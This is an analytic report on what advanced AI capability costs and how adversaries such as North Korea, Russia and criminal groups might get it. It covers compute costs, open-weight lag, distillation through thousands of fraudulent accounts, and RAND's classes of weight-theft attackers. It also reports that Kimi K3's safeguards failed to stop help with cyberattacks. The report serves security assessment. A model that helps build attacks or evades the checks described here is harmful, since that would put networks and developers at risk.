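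Small actors may gain less from new training methods than leaders do, because the gains can grow with the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design, at different scales. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP would make it more than 20,000 times as efficient, though no run in the experiments exceeded 10^18. If the extension is even roughly right, a rate measured on large models will overstate how fast costs fall for a group with little compute. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study is a similar reason for caution, because its trend implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but no pair of models in its data shows one that large.

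Small actors may also be unable to invent the methods themselves. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, University of Chicago researchers found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and test. A group without that compute would have to copy the advances.

These points suggest that the forecast rate should depend on the actor. For a group that works from published methods and has no stronger model to learn from, it is reasonable to assume that the cost falls by a factor of three to six a year. For a group that can distil a good model, a factor of 10 to 20 is defensible for the first year. I have found no good reason to apply a factor of 60 a year for longer than that.

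### What a billion-dollar capability costs later

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, projected that the cost of training a model to any given level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or nearly fourfold a year. This rate results if the compute needed halves every eight months and hardware price performance doubles every two years, so the projection in effect combines the 2024 estimate of algorithmic progress with cheaper chips.

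The table starts from a capability whose final training run costs $1 billion in rented chips today. Each row multiplies the algorithmic rate by 1.3 to account for cheaper chips, except the CNAS row, which already includes hardware.

| Estimate | Algorithms, per year | With cheaper chips | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 3.9× | $256 million | $66 million | $17 million |
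| CNAS, 2024 | included | 4× | $251 million | $63 million | $16 million |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 7.8× | $128 million | $16 million | $2.1 million |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 20.8× | $48 million | $2.3 million | $111,000 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 78× | $13 million | $164,000 | $2,100 |

The bottom right-hand figure is not believable. It would mean matching a billion-dollar model with about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what DeepSeek-V3 used. MIRI's data cover two and a half years, with most of the individual lines covering less than one, and they don't show that such a fall could continue for three years.

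After three years the highest and lowest cost figures differ by a factor of 8,000, but the dates they imply are much closer. A group with $20 million for the final run can afford the capability after two years and ten months at the slowest rate in the table, and after eleven months at the fastest. Because costs fall exponentially, a large error in the price causes a modest error in the date. Analysts should therefore forecast a range of dates for when an actor's budget will be enough, instead of the model's cost in a given year.

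The last section's cautions about the starting price also apply here. The table leaves out experiments, staff and data, and nobody has shown that their costs fall at the same rate. It also assumes that the actor can rent the newest chips. An actor that has to keep using today's chips would save only through better algorithms. If those cut the cost threefold each year, its final training run would still cost $37 million after three years, instead of $17 million.

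CNAS estimated that export controls, if they worked as well as possible, would make actors on older chips pay about ten times as much by 2027 and put them two to three years behind the frontier. The delay follows from the rate of progress CNAS assumed. Algorithmic progress that halves costs every eight or nine months would offset a tenfold increase in a little over two years, while progress that cuts costs 16-fold a year would offset it in ten months.

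### The cost of running many copies

Suppose one copy of a very large model runs on two of the eight-chip servers that ChinaTalk priced at about $450,000 each. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 16 chips costs about $23,000 a month. A thousand copies would need 16,000 chips, which would cost $900 million to buy or $280 million a year to rent. Each copy can answer many requests at once, so a thousand could serve a large organisation or run a great many automated agents.

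How many copies of a model an actor needs depends on what it wants to do. MIRI's post cites research in which language models wrote working exploits, programs that take advantage of a software flaw, for about $24 per success. Someone who wants to break into one network can afford many such exploits. Reading a whole population's messages, or checking all of a country's software for flaws, takes far more computing, and no saving on the training run would cover the cost.

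Running a model also gets cheaper. A 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. However, a model that was cheap to train is not always cheap to run. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B needed about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and did better on tests. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per word and wrote many more words per answer.

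Falling prices do not change the ratio between two actors' stocks of chips either. A state with a hundred times as many chips as another actor can run a hundred times as many copies of the same model. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025) note in the conference version of their paper that this leaves the leaders an advantage even near a performance ceiling, since they can use more copies for defence. A forecasting question should therefore specify the scale of use, because a group that could train a model to find software flaws by 2028 might still have only enough chips to search a few targets at a time.

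## Comparing the cost with what a state or group has

A group with $20 million can train a model with last year's capability only if somebody will sell it $20 million worth of chip time. Many of the actors that worry governments cannot buy that chip time lawfully. So besides comparing the price with the budget, an analyst has to consider chips, electricity, skilled people and how long the actor can wait.

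### Finding what runs out first

1. Write down what the capability needs at the date in question, in physical units (chips, megawatts, people, months) as well as dollars.
2. Write down what the actor has in the same units, leaving out money it cannot spend or needs elsewhere.
3. Find the resource with the largest shortfall. Economists call this the binding constraint, because more of anything else will not help until it eases.
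4. Ask whether the actor can turn a resource it has plenty of into the scarce one, then compare again.

The last step, comparing the cost with what a state or group has, requires most of the judgement because some resources can substitute for others. Money can buy chips if someone will sell them. Half as many chips can do the same training run in twice the time. Newer chips use less electricity for the same work, and good engineers can reduce the number of chips needed.

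The comparison uses two runs from the section on training costs, one at the frontier in mid-2025 and one for a strong but much cheaper model from late 2024.

| Final run only | Grok 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips | $490 million | $5.6 million |
| Buying the cluster | $5.2 billion, or about $7 billion with the site | about $100 million without the site |
| Chips and time | 102,500 H100s for 100 days | 2,048 H800s for 57 days |
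| Electricity | 146 megawatts | about 3 megawatts |

Experiments and failed runs come on top.

An actor that wants a fixed capability, such as a model that finds software flaws as well as the best models of 2025 did, can get it for less money each year it waits. Waiting makes it more expensive to reach the frontier, however, because the leading developers keep spending more.

### North Korea's money

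Theft is North Korea's best-documented source of foreign money. Finance.ua's *Хакери з КНДР викрали криптовалюту на $7,4 млрд у 2026 році*, a Ukrainian summary of figures from the blockchain-tracing companies Chainalysis and TRM Labs, reports that North Korean hackers stole $1.3 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, $2 billion in 2025 and $7.4 billion in 2026.

Most of the 2026 total came from one night, 29 October, when hackers took about $6.36 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, in some 20 minutes (Martin, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, 2026). Both tracing companies blamed North Korea with high confidence. The FBI identified the hackers as a North Korean group it calls TraderTraitor (The Korea Times, *US obtains court approval to seize, restrain over $1.2 bil. stolen*, 2026).

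Tether and Circle, which issue dollar-linked tokens and can block any wallet that holds them, blocked about $1.8 billion of the stolen money within 40 minutes. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer that could do the same. Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026) cites TRM Labs as saying that the hackers still held about $2.4 billion in those two currencies two days later. The latest official count, in the US Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026), is dated 23 November. By then the United States had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, and prosecutors had asked a court to order the forfeiture of $1.1 billion.

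That leaves roughly $3.4 billion before laundering costs, a better figure for an assessment than the headline one. Finance.ua puts the gross $7.4 billion at nearly half of North Korea's GDP, using a UN estimate of $16.45 billion for 2023. Subtracting the $2.9 billion lowers the share to 27 per cent, which is still very large for one year's theft.

At rental prices, $3.4 billion would pay for Grok 4's final run about seven times, and the thefts of 2025 alone would have paid for it four times. But US sanctions and export rules keep American cloud companies from serving Pyongyang, so the cost of buying matters more. North Korea could not afford the $7 billion cluster. A cluster half the size, running for 200 days, would cost about $3.5 billion, or everything left from the Binance theft, not counting experiments. The money also has other uses. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across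 Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* (2026) notes that what North Korean IT workers earn abroad under false identities pays for weapons as well as ports and other infrastructure.

A frontier programme would therefore be hard to fund even with the proceeds of the largest cryptocurrency theft on record. Those proceeds could comfortably fund a capability one or two years behind the frontier, where the constraint is something other than money.

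### Its chips, electricity and people

The best public evidence on North Korea's hardware comes from papers by its own scientists. In June 2026 the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a South Korean state think tank, published a study of the AI papers that researchers at Kim Il Sung University and other North Korean institutions had placed in international journals since 2023. The study, summarised in the Taiwanese news report *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026), found that the researchers had used Nvidia's Tesla P100, a data-centre chip, its GeForce RTX 2070, a card for video games, and Qualcomm's Snapdragon 820, a phone processor. All three went on sale between 2016 and 2018. INSS concluded that North Korea had at least laboratory servers and consumer cards, enough for repeated experiments in face recognition, speech synthesis and video tracking, but not necessarily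 any large AI installation.

By Nvidia's specifications, a P100 performs about 2 × 10^13 half-precision operations a second, roughly a fiftieth of an H100. If a North Korean institute had 100 of them, a number chosen only for illustration, DeepSeek-V3's training run would take it about 160 years. Finishing Grok 4's run in 100 days would take five million P100s, which would draw about 3 gigawatts with their cooling. By South Korean official estimates, North Korea's entire electricity output is about 25 terawatt-hours a year, an average of 2.9 gigawatts.

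The same 100 chips would be plenty for some purposes. At 25 per cent utilisation they could do the 10^20 operations that went into AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, in two or three days. *North Korea's AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, a column by Kim, a political scientist at Seoul National University, argues more generally that North Korea lacks the chips, data and power for cutting-edge models, but that limited AI built into drones and missiles can still do serious damage. In October 2026 the country demonstrated lightweight models in drones, rocket launchers and cruise missiles.

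Published papers show only the minimum hardware a state has. A military laboratory with better chips would have no reason to name them in a journal, and INSS thinks the old chips arrived second-hand or through third countries, so newer ones might too. The discussion of export controls covers how many could get through. Even so, the gap between a few laboratory servers and 100,000 H100s is so wide that moderate errors in the evidence would not close it.

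A lack of electricity would stop North Korea only if it tried to train on its old chips. 윤 (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, a scholarly article on North Korea's cyber and AI strategy, lists energy problems among the structural constraints, alongside weak hardware and a shortage of data caused by the country's closed network. Energy is a problem for the country as a whole, but a Grok 4-sized cluster of modern chips would need about 5 per cent of average national electricity output. A state that puts weapons before households could find that much, although keeping the supply steady at one site would be harder. The data shortage probably matters more for Korean-language services at home than for a large general model, because most of the text for pre-training is on the open internet, where the state's hackers already work.

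Skilled people are harder to count. 머니투데이's *세계대회 휩쓸었던 PC바둑 개발자도 있다...북한 AI 기술에 '깜짝'* (2026) reports a talk in which Choi Hyun-kyu of the Korea Institute of Science and Technology Information rejects the common belief that North Korea has no AI specialists. Its programmers won several world computer-Go championships with software they began in the 1990s, and he believes the people who led that work are now in defence science. In 2025 a Kim Il Sung University team published a paper that analysed the designs of ChatGPT and Meta's Llama and claimed to train such models more efficiently. Choi calls the country a resource-constrained fast follower that adapts foreign open-source models well but cannot reach the stage of model-building that needs huge capital. The chatbot it exhibited in November 2026 fits that description. He also warns that outsiders still need to verify the performance North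 Korea claims.

Some of North Korea's specialists learn while working for foreign companies. 38 North describes a North Korean IT worker who interviewed with an AI company under a false identity, using answers from a language model. About 20 other companies with AI jobs showed interest in the worker the same day. Some of these workers have orders to steal their employers' technology. The article also reports that North Korea has new research units near the universities that train hackers, such as Research Center 227 of the military intelligence agency.

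INSS put North Korea's cyber-warfare staff at about 8,400 in August 2024, and VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려* repeats the figure. These people break into networks, a skill that has little in common with keeping thousands of chips training in sync for months. There is no public sign that anyone in North Korea has run training on that scale.

### By the end of 2027?

The first section raised the question of whether North Korea could, by the end of 2027, run a model that finds software flaws as well as the best model of late 2025 did. We can now answer this for the training route, using Grok 4, released in July 2025, as a stand-in for that capability. The previous section suggested that, for a group working from published methods, the compute needed falls three- to sixfold a year, or 9- to 36-fold over two years.

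| Resource | Grok 4's final run | Same capability, end-2027 methods | What North Korea has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for chips and site | $7 billion | $190–780 million | up to $3.4 billion from the Binance theft |
| Chips, for a 100-day run | 102,500 H100s | 2,800–11,400 H100s | laboratory servers and consumer cards from 2016–2018 |
| Electricity | 146 MW | 4–16 MW | about 2,900 MW in the whole country |
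| People | a large, experienced team | a smaller team that can copy known methods | good mathematicians, no known experience of large runs |

Chips run out first, with the requirement exceeding the supply by a factor of hundreds or thousands, and money is the second-to-last resource to run out. If the North Koreans could also distil a stronger foreign model, a tenfold saving in the first year and a further sixfold saving in the second would cut the number of H100s they need to smuggle from 100,000 to about 1,700.

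At the three companies with known figures, research compute cost four to ten times as much as the final runs. On the same chips, that would stretch 100 days to between 400 and 1,000. There are about 390 days between early December 2026 and the end of 2027. To train the model by then, North Korea would need several thousand modern chips running almost immediately and a development programme with much less waste than most. With two more years and the same chips, it would have a reasonable chance of succeeding.

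This answer covers only training. Running a single copy of a finished model takes a few servers, so the answer may be different for copying a model.

### Russia and Iran

Russia has far more of everything on the list except access to new chips. Its largest bank, state-controlled Sberbank, made a profit of 1.58 trillion roubles (about $17 billion) in 2024, and could buy the $7 billion cluster with five months' earnings. The country has more than 250 gigawatts of generating capacity. Russian companies also train large models. In November 2025 Sberbank published the weights of GigaChat 3 Ultra, a preview model with 702 billion weights that the bank said it had trained from scratch. The model is slightly larger than DeepSeek-V3, which came out eleven months earlier, though size alone does not show that it is as good.

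Public information about Russia's chips is old. In 2021, before the invasion of Ukraine and the export bans that followed, the internet company Yandex described three supercomputers with a total of 3,776 Nvidia A100s. An A100 has a little under a third of an H100's peak speed, so these equal about 1,200 H100s. In theory, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final run in about 100 days, while Grok 4's final run would take them more than 23 years. Any chips Russian firms have bought since then would shorten these times, but the firms have little reason to publicise their purchases.

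Iran has less of each. In March 2025 its government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, which officials said would keep working if the country lost its internet connection. In the summer of 2025 the authorities repeatedly closed offices and banks to save electricity. A cluster for a two-year-old capability needs only a few megawatts, so the power shortage would not rule one out, but it would make a 146-megawatt site very hard to run. Iran has also already suffered US airstrikes, and a large site would be an obvious target.

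No reliable count of Russia's or Iran's AI chips is public, but global data give a rough upper limit. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's database of large clusters to estimate that the United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Russia and Iran share the remaining 5 per cent, around 72,000 H100s, with Japan, Britain, India, South Korea and the Gulf states. Together, the known chips outside the United States, China and the European Union would not have matched the cluster in the Grok 4 example. Epoch AI can count only reported clusters, so this limit is less reliable for secretive states than for open ones.

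### States that could pay openly

Some governments have the money and face no embargo. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the United Arab Emirates has put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and that Saudi Arabia's state company Humain has more than $100 billion in planned investment behind it. Either sum would buy more than a dozen clusters like the one in the Grok 4 example. The UAE has also produced its own open-weight models, the Falcon family.

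These states lack the freedom to use the chips as they like. The UAE got its agreement for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus by accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The main constraint on a state in that position is the need for another government's consent, which oil money cannot remove. CNAS found the same pattern more widely in its Sovereign AI Index, which Woodward and Rogoyski cite. About 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American.

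Abecassis and colleagues, who include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and researchers at Oxford's AI governance institute, propose that mid-sized powers pool their resources. They think none could sustain a frontier programme alone without moving to something like a wartime economy. They project that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026, $2.8 billion in 2027 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion, $10.8 billion and $20.6 billion over the same years. To get these figures, they extend Epoch AI's 2025 estimates for Grok 4's run and Grok 3's cluster at past growth rates of 2.4 times a year for runs and 1.9 for clusters. They warn that such figures need caution, and they quote a much higher forecast of $5–10 billion per run by 2026 from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

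In their data, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in known clusters in October 2025. If those chips had done nothing else, they could have completed the 246 million chip-hours used to train Grok 4 in about 130 days. A $1.1 billion run at $2 per chip-hour would take them about 290 days. So the coalition could have reproduced a frontier model of 2025 on the hardware it already had, but would then have had trouble keeping up. This estimate is optimistic because it treats clusters in six countries as one machine. Abecassis and colleagues think training software can link distant data centres for some of the work, but they accept that a single large site would still perform somewhat better.

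The European Union plans to add four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this plan with one American site, xAI's Colossus 2, which has about 550,000 current-generation chips. The plan also depends on importing American processors, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as its American competitors.

The blueprint is more optimistic about the supply of researchers. Abecassis and colleagues found that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers on Google Scholar either come from or work in a country other than the United States and China. This is weak evidence, because the count includes people such as a Canadian who has spent 20 years in California and has no wish to leave, and because citation counts favor old papers over recent experience with large training runs. More usefully, the blueprint notes that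 Meta appeared to have struggled to reach the frontier, despite plenty of compute and data, partly because it lacked enough leading researchers. The same shortage could hold back a coalition of governments.

Time may be even scarcer. If governments spent two years negotiating who hosts the data centre and who owns the results, a leading training run would cost six times as much by the time they finished, on the blueprint's projection. The precedents it cites, such as CERN and Airbus, took years to set up, and it says that an AI partnership would have to move considerably faster. A coalition that wanted only a dependable model of its own, a year or two behind the best, would have no such deadline. Abecassis and colleagues reject that goal because they expect the leaders' advantages to grow and think the United States and China will eventually stop releasing their strongest open models.

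### Criminal and armed groups

The companies that build frontier models are non-state actors. Anthropic spent more than $7 billion on compute in 2025, and only a few governments could devote that much to AI. Its resources depend on being a lawful business, with investors, customers, cloud contracts and staff who can work there openly. A criminal group lacks these even when it has money.

Some non-state groups have had a lot of money. US prosecutors said in 2024 that the LockBit ransomware gang had taken at least $500 million from its victims since about 2020, and that the man they named as its leader had received at least $100 million of it. His share would have paid for DeepSeek-V3's final training run 18 times over. Grok 4's final run would have taken all the gang's income from those four years. Armed groups that hold territory can raise more. The International Centre for the Study of Radicalisation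 at King's College London estimated the Islamic State's income at between $1 billion and $1.9 billion in 2014, its highest-earning year.

For a DeepSeek-sized run, either kind of group would run short of engineers, chips or physical security before it ran out of money. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* lists about 200 contributors. A gang that tried to recruit even a tenth as many experienced engineers would attract police attention, and its best candidates could earn more legally. Renting 2,048 good chips for two months requires a contract with a provider that will want to know who its customer is. An armed group could seize a power station, but it could not easily protect a data centre from aircraft for the length of a run.

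These obstacles are smaller for smaller training runs. A few skilled people with a few dozen chips can fine-tune an existing model, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of adapting an open-weight model to a national language or specialism at under $10 million. Their figure is meant for small states, but a criminal group could afford it too. A gang has very little reason to pay for pre-training when it can start from published weights, so a report that one is "building its own AI" probably means that it is adapting an existing model.

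### Can only great powers build advanced AI?

The claim is nearly right at the current frontier. All 50 of the top-ranked foundation models in CNAS's index come from the United States or China, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that no other state is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability. But "great powers" is a loose description, since Russia has nuclear weapons and a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and has produced nothing close to the frontier. The builders are companies, concentrated in two countries because of capital, customers, engineers and, in the American case, easy access to the best chips.

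The claim is wrong for models two years old. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier in December 2024. If the compute needed to reach its performance has fallen threefold a year since then, matching it now would take about 310,000 chip-hours, or 130 H800s for 100 days. At around $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server and network, the hardware would cost $6.5 million. A mid-sized company, a large university or the government of a small country could pay for that. Finding people who have trained such a model before would be harder, and an embargoed state would still have to get the 130 chips.

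How much a two-year lag matters depends on what two-year-old models can do, which changes over time. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre on how the best public models performed, over eighteen months, in a simulated attack on a company network. At the start they made almost no progress. By the end the best one completed more than half of the attack, and a full attempt cost about £65. A group limited to models from late 2024 would get little help breaking into a network. If the two-year lag holds, the same group will have a model from early 2026 by early 2028.

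## Checking for ways to get a model without training one

North Korea cannot train a strong model by the end of 2027, mainly because it lacks chips. That shortage matters much less if it can get a finished model from somebody else. It could try four routes: downloading open weights, distilling a stronger model, stealing a developer's weights, and using a hosted model under a false identity. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) mathematically models which actors a developer holds up by keeping its weights private. In the model, an actor's delay is the time taken by whichever route succeeds first. Closing one route may therefore add very little delay if another is almost as quick.

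| Route | What the actor ends up with | Main costs | Traces it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading open weights | a permanent copy, some months behind the frontier | chips to run it | usually none |
| Distillation | its own model, with some of a stronger model's abilities | accounts with the provider, chips, engineers | unusual traffic in the provider's records |
| Theft of weights | a permanent copy of a current model | an intelligence operation, then chips to run the model | perhaps a break-in that the developer notices |
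| Hosted model, false identity | answers, for as long as the account lasts | usage fees and a convincing identity | a record of requests |

### How far open weights trail the frontier

Epoch AI measures the lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. It put the average lag from January to late May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

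For each date, the method takes the best open-weight model released by then and finds the last day on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of those recalculations. This is a generous test, and the average lag rises to six months if the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's.

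Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI released on 20 April 2026, shows the difference. It scored 151.6, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 18 November 2025 (153.5). On the central scores, it was at least five months behind when it was released. But its uncertainty range ran from 148.4 to 159.3, so it can count as matching newer models under the generous test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, has measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, but only in hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models on two kinds of test.

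One test is a set of 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and cryptography. The easiest need only a technical background, and the hardest are for people with more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

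The other test is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model must attack from start to finish without help. AISI's main example is a company network of about 20 machines, where the attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when new.

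AISI puts the overall lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models from January to September 2025. It treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. The ranges also lack active defenders, so success on one does not show that a model could break into a well-guarded network.

The lag has grown slightly by Epoch AI's measure, which covers general ability, and shrunk by AISI's, which covers a single field, so both can be right. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs. An analyst should use the measure closest to the capability in question and treat a general average as a fallback.

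### What an attack costs on an open model

AISI also compared prices. A run on the cyber range used up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. It cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short exercises that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro.

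V4-Pro got less far for its $1.19. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other providers. Someone who runs the weights in secret pays for chips and electricity instead, and a small group whose chips sit idle most of the day will pay more per token than a busy provider does. Still, at the advertised price, 100 attempts with V4-Pro would cost about $120, which would not deter even a poor group.

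### Why the lag is not an adversary's own delay

Both measures count from the release of a closed model. Developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch AI thinks its figure tends to understate the true gap. It also notes that open models do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public tests.

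An average also hides sudden jumps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability since AISI began testing. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat those gains. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, is a reason to doubt that they will. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on a general index of ability. But when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 on writing exploits for 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

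An adversary also needs hardware to run the model it downloads. K3's 2.8 trillion weights fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 20 chips, or three eight-chip servers. ChinaTalk priced these servers at about $450,000 each, for a total of about $1.35 million, which a state can afford and most criminals cannot. Smaller open models need far less hardware. Serving many users is much harder, and Moonshot itself temporarily stopped taking new subscribers because it ran short of capacity.

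Two factors shorten the delay. AISI says its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did not adapt them to the tasks, which a determined group would do. An adversary may also have an account with a closed provider, which would leave it with almost no delay for some purposes.

### Distillation: the accusations of 2026

A developer can distill a model using only its answers. They can train a new model on those answers, and also have the stronger model grade the new one's work and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model when the competitor's terms forbid it.

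On 12 February 2026 OpenAI wrote to the US House committee on competition with China to complain that DeepSeek was free-riding on the work of leading American developers, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. OpenAI said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had hidden their traffic behind third-party services.

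Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) followed eleven days later. It accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, which adds that DeepSeek focused on reasoning and used Claude to grade answers, while Moonshot focused on tool use. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

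The accusations grew during the year. In June Anthropic told American officials that people linked to Alibaba had run the largest campaign yet against it. The US National Security Agency published an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that the agencies behind it accused six Chinese companies. Anthropic's own list had reached seven. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives a figure of 151 million exchanges for Alibaba, but it is an automated summary of a security news report, so the figure needs checking against Anthropic's own statement.

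### The evidence and the replies

Anthropic said it had linked the accounts to the companies by comparing network addresses, account data and signs of shared infrastructure, and that industry partners had confirmed some of this (Miller (2026), in *Anthropic Identifies Illicit Campaigns Targeting Its AI Models*). These are normal methods for tracing online abuse, but Anthropic holds the records and outsiders cannot easily check them. Anthropic also had a policy interest in the finding. It argued that the campaigns justified American chip controls, because Chinese progress depended partly on American models and distilling at scale needs advanced chips (Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*).

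The companies have said very little. None of the three that Anthropic named in February had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story, and Alibaba did not answer the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. The newspaper's article, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), instead quotes Tian Feng, a former head of the research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls distillation a standard industry technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". China's government rejected the American claims in September. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that it also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models.

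Another common reply is that American companies trained their own models on other people's writing without permission. Computer Weekly opens its article with this point, and Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that any serious argument has to address it. The point weakens the moral complaint but is irrelevant to whether the campaigns happened or how much they helped.

Nobody has publicly measured how much distillation helped, which is the important question for an assessment. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry. Just Security says the gain is hard to judge from outside and probably varies with the ability being copied and the skill of the developer copying it.

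If we assume that each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of answer, the total would be 32 billion tokens, about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. That is too little to replace pre-training, but it would be valuable in post-training, where a small amount of good data can improve a model considerably. At $25 per million tokens, the output price Taboga lists for Claude Opus 4.8, the answers would cost $800,000, a trivial sum for a large company. Keeping thousands of accounts open is harder. One network that Anthropic found was running more than 20,000 at once and replacing banned accounts within hours.

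None of the accused is a sanctioned state's laboratory or a criminal group. Such a laboratory or group could distil on a small scale, but it would still need a starting model, engineers and enough chips for fine-tuning. Distillation by others matters more to them. If a Chinese company copies abilities from Claude into its own model and publishes the weights, anyone can download that model, which may lack Claude's safeguards. Measures that stopped Chinese companies from distilling American models might therefore lengthen North Korea's lag too.

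Distillation is also limited because American providers refuse many requests for help with attacks, which leaves less attack skill in the answers to copy. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on exploits.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who takes a developer's weights avoids the wait for a comparable open model. Compared with downloading a free model, the thief gains a few months of progress and any abilities that no open model has. That would not justify the effort for most groups, but it might for a state that wants a model its developer has chosen not to release.

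The standard assessment of the risk is *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. They described 38 ways to get at a developer's weights, including software flaws, bribed staff and tampered hardware, and sorted attackers into five classes by the effort they could make:

1. amateurs with up to about $1,000 and a few days
2. professional hackers with about $10,000 and a few weeks
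3. criminal syndicates and insiders with up to $1 million and several months
4. leading state agencies on an ordinary operation, with about $10 million and a year
5. the most capable states on a top priority, with up to $1 billion and years of work

The study defines five security levels, each meant to stop most attacks by the corresponding class of attacker. It concluded that developers could not yet reach the highest level, and that doing so would take years of work and help from governments. North Korea's hackers work for a state and steal cryptocurrency on a very large scale, so they belong at least in the fourth class.

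The study's security levels have stayed useful longer than any description of companies' security could. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses them to state how well the company should protect a dangerous model. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it aimed to stop criminal groups and most other thieves, but not the most sophisticated attackers. One of its measures limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Copying two terabytes takes about four and a half hours at one gigabit a second but half a year at one megabit a second, so a low limit gives defenders time to notice a theft. Companies have published far less about whether their measures would work against a state.

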